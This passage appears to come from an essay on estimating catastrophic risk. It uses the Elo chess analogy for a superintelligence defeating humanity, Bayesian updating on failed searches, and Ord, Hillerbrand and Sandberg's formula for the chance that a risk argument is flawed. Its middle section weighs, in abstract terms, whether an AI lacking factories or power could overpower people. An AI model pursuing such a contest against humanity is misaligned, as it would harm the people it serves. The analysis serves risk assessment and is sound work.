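Someone who plays chess against a far better player can expect to lose without knowing which moves will do it. Chess ratings even say how confident they should be:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−rating gap ÷ 400))

Under the Elo rating formula, a chess player rated 400 points above their opponent is expected to score about 91% of the available points, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score 99%. The formula uses only the difference in ratings, with no information about openings or tactics. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that we can predict a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how it would do so. If they are right, the missing details in AI scenarios are only weak evidence of safety.

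A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a workable route to extinction exists, and researchers look for one and find nothing. If they had only a 20% chance of finding a route that existed, the probability falls to 44%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.44

If researchers start with a 50% probability that a physically possible route to catastrophe exists, and their search had a 90% chance of finding such a route, then finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9%. A failed search is some evidence of safety if it could have succeeded, and the evidence is stronger when the search is more thorough. RAND's search covered only three threats.

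*AI is not normal technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses the history of chess to suggest that their argument may become much less convincing over time. Teams of people and computers once outplayed computers alone, so people could believe that human judgement would always add something, but at the top level it no longer does.

Chess ratings are calculated from many real games played under fixed rules, but there is no record of games between humanity and a superintelligence from which to calculate the gap in skill. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces. A grandmaster with only a king left can't checkmate anyone, and in noughts and crosses a careful child can always force a draw, however skilled the opponent.

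An AI that starts without factories, robots or its own electricity may be in a similar position to the lone king, at least until it persuades people to supply them. The chess argument assumes that the AI has enough resources to turn intelligence into victory, which is one of the main things researchers need to find out. It also assumes that the AI is playing against people. That assumption needs separate evidence about the AI's goals, because being able to win is not evidence that it would want to.

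The analogy is far more convincing for an AI that already runs much of the economy, and so would have many of the pieces, than for one confined to a few rented computers.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Even a reassuring calculation leaves some risk, because it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

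X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and a risk report normally gives only this number. The last two terms cover the possibility that the argument is flawed.

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure.

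A risk can be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong, although people sometimes shorten this argument to the claim that it can't. In the example, the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, but the risk is only about one in a million, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientists make serious mistakes. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors should be higher. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

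An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, because its model leaves out something important, or because somebody makes an arithmetical mistake:

chance of a sound argument = chance the theory is adequate × chance the model is adequate if the theory is × chance the arithmetic is correct

With invented values of 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, the chance of a sound argument is 98.8%, which leaves a 1.2% chance of a flaw. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, for example, used an inadequate model. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because they assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

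Extremely small estimates are especially vulnerable. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10^40. With the same one in 1,000 values as before, the risk would still be one in a million, and a smaller calculated figure would barely change that. A separate argument that didn't rely on the same assumptions would help more. For example, the Moon's survival under cosmic rays reassured physicists without requiring them to calculate exactly what happens in a collision.

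The same formula applies to RAND's finding that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Suppose firing every warhead would have no chance of killing everyone if RAND's argument is sound. If there were a 5% chance that the argument had a serious flaw, and a 2% chance of extinction in that case, the overall risk from firing every warhead would be 0.1%.

The formula makes less difference to many estimates of AI risk because they are already large. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". Allowing for mistakes can also raise or lower such estimates. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Carlsmith's original 5% estimate rests on a flawed argument. The overall estimate would fall to about 4% if the true risk in that case were 0.1%, but rise to 14% if it were 50%.
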